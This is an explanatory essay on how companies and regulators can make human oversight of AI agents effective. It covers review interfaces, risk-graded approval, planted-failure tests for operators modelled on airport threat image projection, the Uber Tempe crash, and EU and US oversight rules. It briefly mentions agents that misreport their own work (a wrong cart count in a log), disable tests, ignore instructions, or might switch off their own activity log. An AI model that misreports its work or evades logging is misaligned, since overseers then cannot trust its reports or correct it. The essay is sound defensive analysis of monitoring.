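### Displays and summaries that lead to the evidence

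A useful display supports each level of situation awareness. For the billing agent, it might show the goal (correct rounding on European invoices), the current state (second attempted fix in place, one test disabled), the uncertainty (no tax rule found for Ireland, standard rate assumed) and the next irreversible step (invoices go out at 18:00). The developer's task is to look for mismatches, such as a disabled test unrelated to the goal.

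People want help catching up when they return to a running task. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, nine of the 12 participants found the existing text, plans or screenshots too long, repetitive or poorly organised. Some valued summaries and screenshots for catching up, but one found it hard to go back after missing a moment.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising an agent on websites designed to manipulate visitors, for example through preselected options. It found that participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised the agent. But the split screen, with the agent's written plan on one side and its live actions on the other, divided their attention. The screen showed what the agent was doing but not why, so participants tried to work out its behaviour instead of examining the website.

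A summary that links to raw logs lets the operator start with a short account and open the evidence behind any claim, though it doesn't ensure that the operator will check. Participants in the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted this kind of overview, but several didn't open all the screenshots behind a claim.

The link must also lead to direct evidence rather than the agent's own account. In the first study's pizza-ordering task, the agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed two. A link from the summary to that log would have seemed to confirm the wrong count. If the billing agent claims that all invoices are correct, the claim should link to the invoices themselves, not to a log entry repeating the claim.

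Mitchell and colleagues suggest using software to compare agents' summaries with raw action logs and flag differences. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests a method for basing reviews of long tasks on evidence, with eight language models as the reviewers. Because the reviewers were models, the test can show whether the method helps software identify consequential decisions, but not whether an operator would understand those decisions or act on them.

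In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Langer and Baum (2026) followed eight tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant for three months. They found that interface design can support some characteristics of good oversight work but not others. Employers, for instance, decide shift lengths and training.

### Matching oversight to the action

Graduated oversight gives each action as much human attention as its risk justifies. Several agent platforms have used versions of it. OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent, asked the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask a person to confirm an action or return control so that the person can change its details. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a reviewer approve, edit or reject each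 use of a tool.

Letting operators edit a proposed action is useful because they may agree with its aim but not its method. Four participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for approval. Some decisions also need a person even when they carry little risk. Participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* were frustrated when an agent chose among several valid options without consulting them, even though it asked before placing an order.

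Several companies chose similar designs, which suggests that the approach is practical but doesn't show that operators catch more failures. Some versions also relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. A company should judge that reliability by checking the agent's results, not by how often operators approve its actions.

Suppose the company also has an office agent that handles email, files and payments. The table sorts ten of its actions by whether the company can undo them and how much harm they could do. The weekly numbers are invented.

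| Action | Times a week | Can the company undo it? | Stakes | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search shared documents | 300 | Nothing to undo | Low | Run |
| Save a draft reply | 120 | Yes | Low | Run |
| Move an internal meeting | 15 | Yes | Low, but affects colleagues | Run and report |
| Rename files in a shared folder | 20 | Yes, from the version history | Low, but affects colleagues | Run and report |
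| Move old files to the recycle bin | 2 | Yes, for 30 days | Moderate | Run and report |
| Email a price quote to a customer | 8 | No | High | Ask first |
| Pay a supplier's invoice | 4 | Rarely | High | Ask first |
| Give a consultant access to customer files | 1 | Only the access, not any copies | High | Ask first |
| Permanently delete signed contracts | 0 | No | Severe | Never |
| Switch off its own activity log | 0 | The log can resume, but the gap remains | Severe | Never |

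The operator gets 13 requests a week instead of 470, plus 37 reported actions that she can review in a daily batch. The company should enforce "never" by withholding the necessary access, since an agent can misread or ignore an instruction.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) similarly proposes explicitly assigning payments, deletions, passwords, permission changes and outside messages to a level of oversight. It also proposes that agents prefer reversible versions of an action. For example, if an agent moves a file to the recycle bin instead of permanently deleting it, the operator can review the deletion afterwards rather than having to approve it first.

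The categories depend on circumstances. Moving a meeting is usually harmless, but it may not be if the other participant is a regulator with a deadline. The company should limit how many files the agent can rename without asking, because renaming 20 is easy to undo but renaming 20,000 could halt other people's work. Searching documents is low-risk here only because the agent can't send what it finds outside the company without approval. By default, the agent should ask before taking any action that isn't on the list.

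Yan's experiment showed that asking the operator first doesn't guarantee a good decision. With only 13 requests a week, however, the company has time for a slower procedure. Before a payment, the operator could open the supplier's invoice and type in the amount and account number without seeing the agent's version. Software would then compare the operator's entries with the agent's and hold the payment if they differ.

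## Testing whether operators still notice failures

A company can give its operators active work and still not know whether they catch failures. It probably already has some data, such as how often the billing developer rejects a change and how long she looks at each one before deciding, but these figures are easy to misread. A more direct test is to plant a known failure among the changes she reviews and see whether she notices it.

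### Why a falling override rate can be good or bad news

The override rate is the share of a system's outputs that the operator rejects or changes. It mixes real catches with needless rejections:

override rate = (error rate × catch rate) + ((1 − error rate) × needless override rate)

Suppose 10% of the agent's changes are faulty. The developer catches 80% of those and needlessly rejects 2% of the good ones, so her override rate is 9.8%. Six months later, the rate has fallen to about 5.1%. The drop has at least two possible explanations.

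| | Error rate | Catch rate | Override rate | Faulty changes approved per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 80% | 9.8% | 20 |
| The agent has improved | 4% | 80% | 5.1% | 8 |
| The developer has stopped paying attention | 10% | 33% | 5.1% | 67 |

A steady override rate doesn't show that an operator still notices failures either. If the developer's catch rate falls to 33% while the share of harmless changes she rejects rises from 2% to 7.2%, her override rate stays at 9.8%. An operator who knows that the company watches this rate can deliberately keep it steady by rejecting a few harmless changes.

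Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking how often operators disagree with an agent over time and as its work becomes more complex. Comparisons within one day are the most useful, because the agent is unlikely to have improved between morning and afternoon. If a developer rejects far fewer of the agent's changes at 17:00 than at 9:00, and the work is similar, she is probably tired.

### Review time and requests for evidence

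Average review time is ambiguous too. Suppose it falls from 120 seconds to 66. The changes may have become simpler, or the developer may still spend 120 seconds each on half of them and click through the rest in 12 seconds each. The company can tell these apart by looking at the individual times, which would fall into two clusters in the second case.

Mitchell and colleagues list two warning signs. Reviews may get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or they may not get longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. Neither sign is proof, since experience can also make reviews shorter. Very short reviews are the most informative, because nobody reads 400 lines of code in five seconds. A long review is weak evidence of attention, because the developer may have left the window open while doing something else. If the company sets a minimum review time, the developer can wait until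 it passes and then approve without reading.

They also propose tracking whether operators request more information when the stakes rise. They reason that someone who stops asking questions has probably stopped reviewing. The proposal is new and untested, and operators would also need to ask less if the summaries improved. It helps to compare how often an operator checks low-stakes and high-stakes tasks. If the developer opens the log for one in five help-page edits and one in five discount rules, the stakes don't seem to affect how she checks. But opening a log takes one click, so this is the easiest of the three measures to fake. Even sincere checking can miss the defect, as it did in *Looks Fine to Me*.

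All three measures have the same gap, which is that the company doesn't know which of the reviewed changes were faulty.

### How airports test their screeners

Airport security closes this gap with threat image projection (TIP), in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of records from a European airport that used TIP on 2.9% of bags. The data covered about 1.2 million inserted images and 728 screeners, who knew the airport was measuring how well they detected threats.

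A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether the software planted it. If so, she examines the bag again without the planted image, because it may also contain a real threat. If not, staff search the bag. Screeners also see a message when they fail to respond to a planted threat in time, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) describe in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*.

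TIP is also meant to counter the low-prevalence effect. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, explains that planted threats make targets seem more common and so keep officers searching.

Laboratory evidence supports this. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T among L-shaped figures. One picture in ten contained a T. When the researchers added 50 extra pictures containing a T to 250 ordinary ones and gave feedback on the extra ones, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary pictures without raising more false alarms. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, extra pictures raised detection from 68% to 76%.

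When the planted pictures all contained the same one of two possible target letters, people got better at finding that letter but not the other. A final experiment suggested that planted pictures work because people come to expect targets more often, and that feedback alone does not explain the improvement. In the first experiment, the planted pictures raised the share of pictures with a target from 10% to 25%, much more than an airport's 2.9%, so the effect at a checkpoint could be much weaker.

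Buser and colleagues tested whether TIP scores reflect how well screeners detect real objects by comparing the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items through in their bags. Screeners found the item in 79% of these tests. The odds of finding it were nearly one and a half times as high for each additional standard deviation in a screener's TIP score. An earlier study with a much smaller sample had found such a link in one set of data but not in another.

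Screeners caught a larger share of planted threats than of smuggled objects. A threat image projection (TIP) score can show that one group detects more than another, or that detection is falling, but someone who catches 90% of planted threats will probably catch less than 90% of real ones.

### Planting failures in an agent's work

Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in agents' output and treating a miss as a sign that the operator needs a break, a different task or retraining. Anthropic's study with 1,053 testers did something similar with dangerous commands, but in a test environment rather than in people's daily work.

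Suppose the company wants to know whether its developer would notice a disabled test. Software copies one of the agent's finished changes, adds an edit that switches off a failing test, and shows her the copy. After she approves or rejects it, the software reveals the planted edit, discards the copy and gives her the original to review. The copy never reaches the live code, so approving it harms nobody. The release system should also refuse any planted change, in case the software fails to discard one.

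The company has to keep planted cases away from anything that learns from operators' decisions. If an operator approved a planted case in which the agent disables tests, and that approval entered the agent's training data, the agent could learn to disable tests. The company should also tell a few security staff which cases are planted, so that nobody wastes time investigating them, and stop planting cases during a real incident.

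Past incidents are a good source of realistic cases, because someone has already missed the failure. The set should cover several kinds of failure, including rare, severe ones, since Becker and colleagues found no benefit for targets they never planted. It should also include harmless changes that look suspicious, such as the removal of a test for a feature that no longer exists. Without them, a developer who rejects everything gets a perfect score. Hofer and Schwaninger found that 333 cabin baggage screeners varied widely in how often they raised alarms on bags without a planted threat, from 0% to 19% of those bags.

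Developers should know that the company plants failures, roughly how often, and what it does with the results, but not which changes it has altered. An operator who knows about the tests may mistake a real failure for one, which perhaps happened with the alert at OpenAI on 27 June 2026. The safest rule is to treat every suspicious change as real until the software shows that it was planted.

### What 20 planted cases can show

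Suppose the developer catches 16 of 20 planted failures, a catch rate of 80%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%, and it narrows slowly as the number of cases grows.

| Planted cases caught | Catch rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 320 of 400 | 80% | 76% to 84% |

If she catches only 12 of the next 20, her catch rate may not have changed. An operator with a constant catch rate of 80% will score 12 or lower about 3% of the time, so among 30 such operators, about one will do so by chance in each round of tests.

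Comparing operators is harder still. Reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences between them. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the average hit rate stayed below 90%. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person, which took 214 on average. The standard formula for changing the length of a test is:

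new reliability = (k × old reliability) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

Here *k* is the new number of cases divided by the old. If 100 cases give a reliability of 0.7, then 20 cases give about 0.32, so two-thirds of the variation in scores would be noise. At the airport's rate of 2.9%, a developer who reviews 40 changes a week would see about one planted case a week and need almost two years to reach 100. Screeners at the checkpoint in the study each saw an average of 345 in six months.

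Test cases that are too easy make operators' scores less reliable, because everyone scores close to 100%. Hofer and Schwaninger compared airport screeners' scores on odd and even days. With an easy set of threats, the correlation was only 0.33 after seven months, while a harder set for checked baggage reached 0.70 after one month. The sets also differed in how the software combined threats with bags, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images as the average hit rate approaches 90%.

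Twenty cases are enough for some questions, though. They can explain the fall in the override rate, because the earlier formula also works in reverse:

error rate = (override rate − needless override rate) ÷ (catch rate − needless override rate)

An override rate of 5.1%, a needless override rate of 2% and a catch rate between 58% and 92% imply that the agent's error rate is between about 3.4% and 5.5%. This range is consistent with an agent that has improved and rules out one that still fails 10% of the time. The calculation assumes that planted failures are as hard to notice as real ones. If planted failures are easier to notice, the true error rate is higher.

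### Surveillance, distrust and gaming

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring operators is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a company can later use the data for other purposes, such as performance reviews. For example, EU rules require extra training for airport screeners whose TIP scores fall below a minimum, and Buser and colleagues report that some airports also reward or penalise staff based on their scores.

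Planted cases are less intrusive than the alternatives, since 20 decisions reveal less about a person than a record of every pause and click. They are also imprecise, which is a reason not to rank people by the results. A company can report results for whole teams, show individual results only to the developer concerned and delete them afterwards. However, a good team average can make it hard to notice one operator who catches almost nothing. If someone catches two of 20, the confidence interval for her catch rate is about 3% to 30%, which is low enough to act on. A reasonable response would be a rest, a conversation and another set of cases before anyone draws conclusions about her ability.

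Even a harmless test can make people feel that their employer is trying to catch them out. It should help to tell them about the test in advance, give immediate feedback, and also test managers who review the agent's work. If the company has already used monitoring data against staff, they have good reason to doubt its promises about the test data.

Operators may also learn to recognise the tests. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 TIP images and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The effect on scores seems modest. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger showed the same images to 83 other screeners and found that threats lying at an odd angle to the rest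 of the bag were easier to detect. They estimate that without such flaws the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

Planted code could be easier to recognize as a test, for instance because its style differs from the agent's or because the edit is missing from the agent's log. CREST warns that making planted targets realistic enough may not yet be possible in some fields. The company can check whether its planted failures look real by mixing them with real ones and asking colleagues who haven't seen any of them to pick out the planted ones. If the colleagues do no better than chance, the operator probably can't tell the two kinds apart either.

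*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a precaution for testing AI agents in which testers include some cases that are impossible to pass honestly, then look for leaked answers if an agent gets a perfect score. A company could be similarly suspicious if an operator catches every planted failure while customers keep reporting wrong invoices.

The last objection is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it. A developer whose bonus depends on planted cases may look for the kinds of failure the company tends to plant and ignore the rest. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, people's eyes went first to shapes that resembled the letter the researchers planted most often, even though no bonus was at stake. Changing the set regularly and not tying pay to the results reduces the problem. Two recommendations that *Optimizing the Score,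 Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes about planted cases for AI systems also make sense for people: checking how much the cases detect and how often they raise false alarms, and reporting the results separately from ordinary accuracy.

### Drills

A planted failure shows whether the developer notices a problem, but the company needs a drill to find out whether she can stop it. For example, on a day the developer doesn't expect, an agent in a copy of the billing system puts a wrong discount rule into use half an hour before the invoices go out. The company records when the alert appears, when she opens it, when she understands it and when the billing run stops. The drill might show that she needs 15 minutes to find out who is allowed to halt the run, which a planted code change would not reveal.

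Some drills should contain no failure, so that the company also learns how often operators stop healthy work. *ReplayRCA* (2026) shows one way to score these interventions. It replays failed and successful agent runs and measures how much a supervisor's interventions change the outcome. One of its five supervisors intervened in eight of 25 successful runs, but did almost no damage because the agents usually finished the task anyway. The supervisors were AI models, so these results don't carry over to people, but the scoring method could. It distinguishes an unnecessary stop that delays work by a minute from one that leaves customer records half moved.

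### Retrospective audits

In a retrospective audit, someone re-examines decisions that operators have already made. Any failures found this way are real, whereas planted cases may be unrealistic.

An audit could also settle the question about the override rate. If the agent has improved, about 0.8% of the changes the developer approved are faulty. If she has stopped paying attention, about 7% are. In a random sample of 200 approved changes, an auditor who recognised every failure would find about two in the first case and 14 in the second. Real auditors miss some, particularly if they tend to overlook the same failures she does, but the difference is large enough that they could miss a fair number and still tell the two cases apart. The auditor shouldn't know what she decided, and the sample should include some changes she rejected, to estimate how often she overrides the agent needlessly.

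An audit of past incidents should establish who noticed each failure and how long it took. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) did this for 22 incidents in one company-style deployment of AI agents. The system ran 4,286 automated tests, and nearly all passed during most of the incidents. People found about 70% of the failures by looking at the product as a user would. The team then set aside 30 minutes a week to look at the product without writing code, and these sessions kept finding more than the automated checks did.

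The collection is mostly failures that the tests missed, so it makes automated checks look worse than they are. It is still a good argument for looking at results as well as logs. The billing developer could spend half an hour a week reading invoices as a customer would.

A follow-up, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), reports that earlier incidents had gone unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. Software now checks daily for the kinds of failure the team already knows. It detected none of the four incidents the team had held back to test it, so people still have to look for new kinds of failure.

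### What the 2025 Dagstuhl seminar proposed

In the summer of 2025, researchers in computing, psychology, philosophy and law met for a week-long seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, and discussed how to evaluate oversight. Their report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), proposes measures at several levels. The examples in the table are invented.

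| What to evaluate | Proposed measures include | Example for the billing agent |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation | Documentation, overall success, costs | Cost of reviewing per wrong invoice prevented |
| The operators | Knowledge, motivation, efficiency, mental load | Whether developers can explain the discount rules |
| The AI system | Performance with and without oversight | Faulty changes that go live with and without a reviewer |
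| The tools for oversight | How understandable they are, how well they help to detect failures | Catch rate with the old and the new summary |
| Interventions | Time to resolution, agreement with procedures | Minutes from the alert to a halted billing run |

The group also recommends comparing different designs and combining quantitative measures with interviews, which can reveal why an operator let something through. It sets no thresholds and presents no test of the measures. Some of these measures, such as knowledge and motivation, describe conditions for good oversight rather than its results.

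The company can best judge the developer's oversight by comparing performance with and without it. Suppose automated checks alone let ten faulty changes per 1,000 go live, and adding her review reduces that to nine. Her review then prevents one failure per 1,000 changes, which matters more than her catch rate on planted cases. The company can run this comparison safely by recording her decisions on changes that stay in a test environment. The seminar's participants also plan a software toolkit to make oversight testable.

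## What the organisation and the law must provide

An operator who misses failures in tests often can't remove the cause herself. Her employer decides how many people watch a system, how long they work and what happens to someone who stops it. Both the operator's lapse and several decisions by other people contributed to a fatal crash in 2018.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

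The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and it ignored her earlier positions each time the classification changed. It also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It therefore failed to predict her path and recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

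Because Uber was concerned about false alarms, it had programmed the car to wait one second before braking in such an emergency. During that second, the software could verify the danger or the operator could take over. But the car did not alert her when the delay began, so the design depended on her noticing the danger without help. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, whereas drivers in experiments take about three seconds on average to resume control.

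The operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

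The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. It described her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, and concluded that Uber had neither adequately recognised that risk nor developed effective countermeasures. The operator had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber's cars had travelled it about 50,000 times.

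Uber used to put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. About five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars, and installed a tablet that made recording easier. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two operators. The NTSB concluded that the change gave the remaining operator more to do and removed someone who could have spotted the danger or reminded her of her duties.

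Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Supervisors still identified 18 operators who had broken the phone ban between April 2017 and February 2018. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's videos, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

The Tempe centre had 254 operators and 16 supervisors. Reviewing ten minutes of video per operator each week would have taken each supervisor less than three hours. The operator looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, so a ten-minute clip of similar behaviour would have been hard to misinterpret.

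The operator could have put her phone away, but she had no control over most of the other failures.

| Failure | Who could have corrected it |
|---|---|
| The operator looked at her phone | The operator, or a supervisor who had checked earlier videos |
| The software ignored the woman's earlier positions | Uber's engineers |
| The car delayed braking without alerting the operator | Uber's engineers |
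| The car's factory-fitted emergency braking was off in self-driving mode | Uber and Volvo, the car's manufacturer |
| One person did the work of two | Uber's managers |
| Nobody routinely reviewed the videos | Uber's managers |
| Arizona approved no safety plan before the tests | The state government |

Volvo's own emergency braking system might have mattered most. The company simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, and the system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, but an independent test with a crash dummy also found that the system prevented the collision or greatly reduced the car's speed.

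### Staffing, shift length and rotation

Uber went back to two operators per car after the crash. The NTSB's case for a second operator is based on an analysis of one crash, not a comparison of cars with one and two operators, so it doesn't show how many crashes a second operator prevents. In the laboratory, searching in pairs did not help people find more of the rare targets.

A second reviewer helps more if they judge independently of the first. Suppose each of two developers catches half of the billing agent's faulty changes. If their misses are unrelated, together they catch 75%. If the second developer adopts the first one's verdict half the time, they catch only about 63%. EDPS distinguishes between reviewers who work in sequence and those who decide in parallel without knowing each other's verdict. Parallel review preserves independence but requires two full reviews, so a company might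 reserve it for actions such as changing the discount rules.

Before the crash, Uber let operators drive for up to ten hours and required a break after at most four and a half. It later limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. Neither rule would have prevented the crash, because the operator had been driving for only about 45 minutes and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. Shorter shifts can help with tiredness and the vigilance decrement, but they don't prevent distractions such as watching television.

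Since workplace studies don't establish a safe shift length, the company can start with a cautious limit and shorten it if operators' catch rates fall late in a shift. At each rotation, the new operator has to learn what the agents are doing. Developers should therefore swap operators when a task ends, or overlap their shifts for a few minutes so that one can brief the other.

Rotation can also protect an overseer's independence. EDPS describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to limit or rotate the terms of people in supervisory roles, such as auditors, so that they don't come to share the interests of the organisation they check. These terms would presumably last months or years, so rotating them wouldn't help overseers stay attentive during a shift.

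### Expertise, training and unaided practice

EDPS considers expert knowledge necessary where nobody else could judge the system's output, such as disease detection in medical scans. However, expertise does not prevent automation bias. In a 2023 experiment that EDPS cites, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience.

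The Tempe operator had completed Uber's three-week training programme, which covered the system's limitations and included exercises with motorised dummies that imitated pedestrians, some of them crossing illegally. The training gave her the ability to respond but didn't keep her watching, and the NTSB ruled out lack of knowledge as a factor in the crash.

Training is still worth the money if it shows people how their own system fails. EDPS recommends teaching operators with real examples of wrong output, and cites research in which seeing failures during training reduced automation bias. It also recommends explaining which mistakes matter most. A bank may want reviewers to avoid blocking honest customers, while a hospital may care more about missed cancers. For the billing agent, a developer could practise on last year's five worst changes and learn which of them had passed the tests.

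Operators also need practice at doing the work without the system. EDPS attributes the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 partly to pilots who relied on automation they didn't understand well enough, and who lacked the means to fly manually when it failed. Neither this crash nor the Polish colonoscopy study can show how much practice is enough, but employers can reserve time for it and leave those hours out of productivity figures. Otherwise, a developer who fixes every tenth billing bug by hand has a reason to stop, because she will close fewer tasks than a colleague who delegates them all.

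### Authority to stop a system, and targets that reward approval

Operators need permission to stop a system and need to know that stopping it won't harm them. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups with different levels of support. Advisers were formally allowed to change the algorithm's classifications, but the EDPS reports that they had too much work and little guidance, and that some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

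A company has to accept many unnecessary stops if it wants operators to act in time. Suppose halting the billing run costs $2,000, while sending out wrong invoices costs $200,000. Halting the run is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real failure is above 1%. If operators halt it each time they see a 5% chance of failure, 19 of 20 stops will be unnecessary, but those 20 stops will cost $40,000 and prevent $200,000 of harm. An operator who has to justify each unnecessary stop to her manager, however, will probably wait until she is nearly certain.

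The company could therefore put in writing that any developer may halt a billing run, and that nobody will count a reasonable stop against her. After the crash, Uber let any employee report a safety concern and request a suspension of testing. This is weaker than the power to stop the tests, because someone else still decides whether to suspend them.

Output targets can undo this protection. Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016 to 2019) compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported, and sent debt notices when the two didn't match. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, investigations found that many processed them without proper review, partly because policies and performance targets favoured the number of notices over their accuracy.

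Pressure can also be less explicit. EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, some of whom received recommendations from AI. Those who did were no more likely to follow a system designed to reduce bias than one that was not. The professionals tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, whether the company stated those interests or implied them.

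Judging the billing developers by tasks closed would create similar pressure. Counting completed reviews wouldn't help, since the quickest way to complete a review is to approve the change. The company could instead set aside time to review each kind of change and leave that time out of individual targets.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Some employers will provide these conditions only if they have to. The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems most heavily, a category that includes many systems for hiring, credit scoring and education. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it.

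| Article | Who owes the duty | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 14, human oversight | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and bring it to a safe stop |
| 26, deployers | Deployer | Follow the instructions for use; give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support; monitor the system; keep its logs for at least six months |
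| 72, post-market monitoring | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and check that it still meets the Act's requirements |

Suppose the company buys a system that ranks job applicants. The vendor must build in a way to override a ranking, and the company must choose a recruiter with the competence and authority to use it. If the company has reason to think the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or rights, it must inform the vendor and the authorities and stop using the system until the risk is resolved. The vendor must keep tracking how the system performs, partly with data that deployers may provide. The billing agent probably falls outside the high-risk category, so the company would have none of these duties for it.

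Article 14 also requires that operators be able to remain aware of automation bias. This safeguard is modest, because warnings and instructions have not prevented that bias in experiments. For high-risk systems in general, the Act sets no minimum catch rate or number of operators, and no limit on shift length. But for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watchlist, it requires two people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

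The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. It says that late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made compliance harder than expected. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before most of these duties would have started to apply. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the postponed duties.

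| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The postponement covers the chapter that contains Articles 14 and 26. Article 72 is in another chapter, but it requires providers to check compliance with the postponed requirements, so it can have little effect before they apply. The amended text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 72*, requires the Commission to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. Providers of stand-alone systems could therefore get the template only three months before their deadline. Where relevant, providers must also analyse how their system interacts with other AI systems, which matters for agents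 that exchange work.

The Omnibus also weakened a training duty that covers AI systems of every risk level, including the billing agent. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy, meaning the knowledge to use AI systems in an informed way. They now have to take measures to support the development of that literacy. EU lawmakers justified the change by citing the burden on smaller companies. Under the new wording, it is easier for a company to comply without showing that its operators understand the system they watch.

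### The rule for US federal agencies

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for US federal agencies' own use of "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must provide suitable human oversight, intervention and accountability, and a fail-safe where practicable. They must also train the system's operators and monitor the system after deployment.

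Agencies had a year to adopt these practices, and they must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing if following it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical work. The memorandum doesn't bind private companies in their own operations, so it would not apply to the billing company. Like the EU's rules, it requires oversight without specifying how many failures an operator must catch.

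### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such rules can do harm. He examined 41 policies and compared what they expect of people with the evidence on how people perform. His argument runs as follows:

- People are mostly unable to perform the oversight that these policies assign to them.
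- A policy that relies on them anyway creates a false sense of security.
- Governments can then adopt flawed or controversial algorithms because a person is formally in charge.
- When something goes wrong, responsibility shifts from the agencies and vendors that chose the algorithm to the people who operate it.

Arizona's 2018 rules on self-driving cars are a good example of rules that reduced scrutiny when an operator was present, without requiring any check that the operator could do the job. Less than three weeks before the Tempe crash, the governor ordered companies testing cars with nobody inside to submit a written statement about safety and legal compliance. Companies with a person in the car did not have to submit one, so Uber didn't.

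EDPS gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe or incorrect. Its providers assumed that doctors would catch the mistakes, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it. EDPS warns that relying on people in this way can also discourage organisations from testing and improving the system.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review that justification. NTSB similarly recommended that Arizona require developers to apply for permission with a plan for managing inattentive operators, and have a group of experts evaluate the plan before any test.

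The first step of Green's argument is stronger for some tasks than others. Experiments on automation bias and rare failures support it for tasks where people have to correct a usually reliable system. But people in Yan's experiment blocked about 60% of an assistant's excessive actions, so poor oversight is not inevitable. The claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because nobody knows which systems governments would have rejected if they could not have pointed to a human overseer.

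### Operators who absorb the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. After a failure, the operator can absorb the moral and legal blame despite having had limited control over the technology, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Elish also argues, in a passage EDPS quotes, that people perform badly when they have to take over suddenly in an emergency.

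The Tempe operator fits this account only partly. The NTSB estimated that she could probably have prevented the crash, and she chose to watch a television show. But Uber had put her alone in a job that people are known to do badly, and had switched off a braking system that might have compensated for her lapse. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in an Arizona court in 2023.

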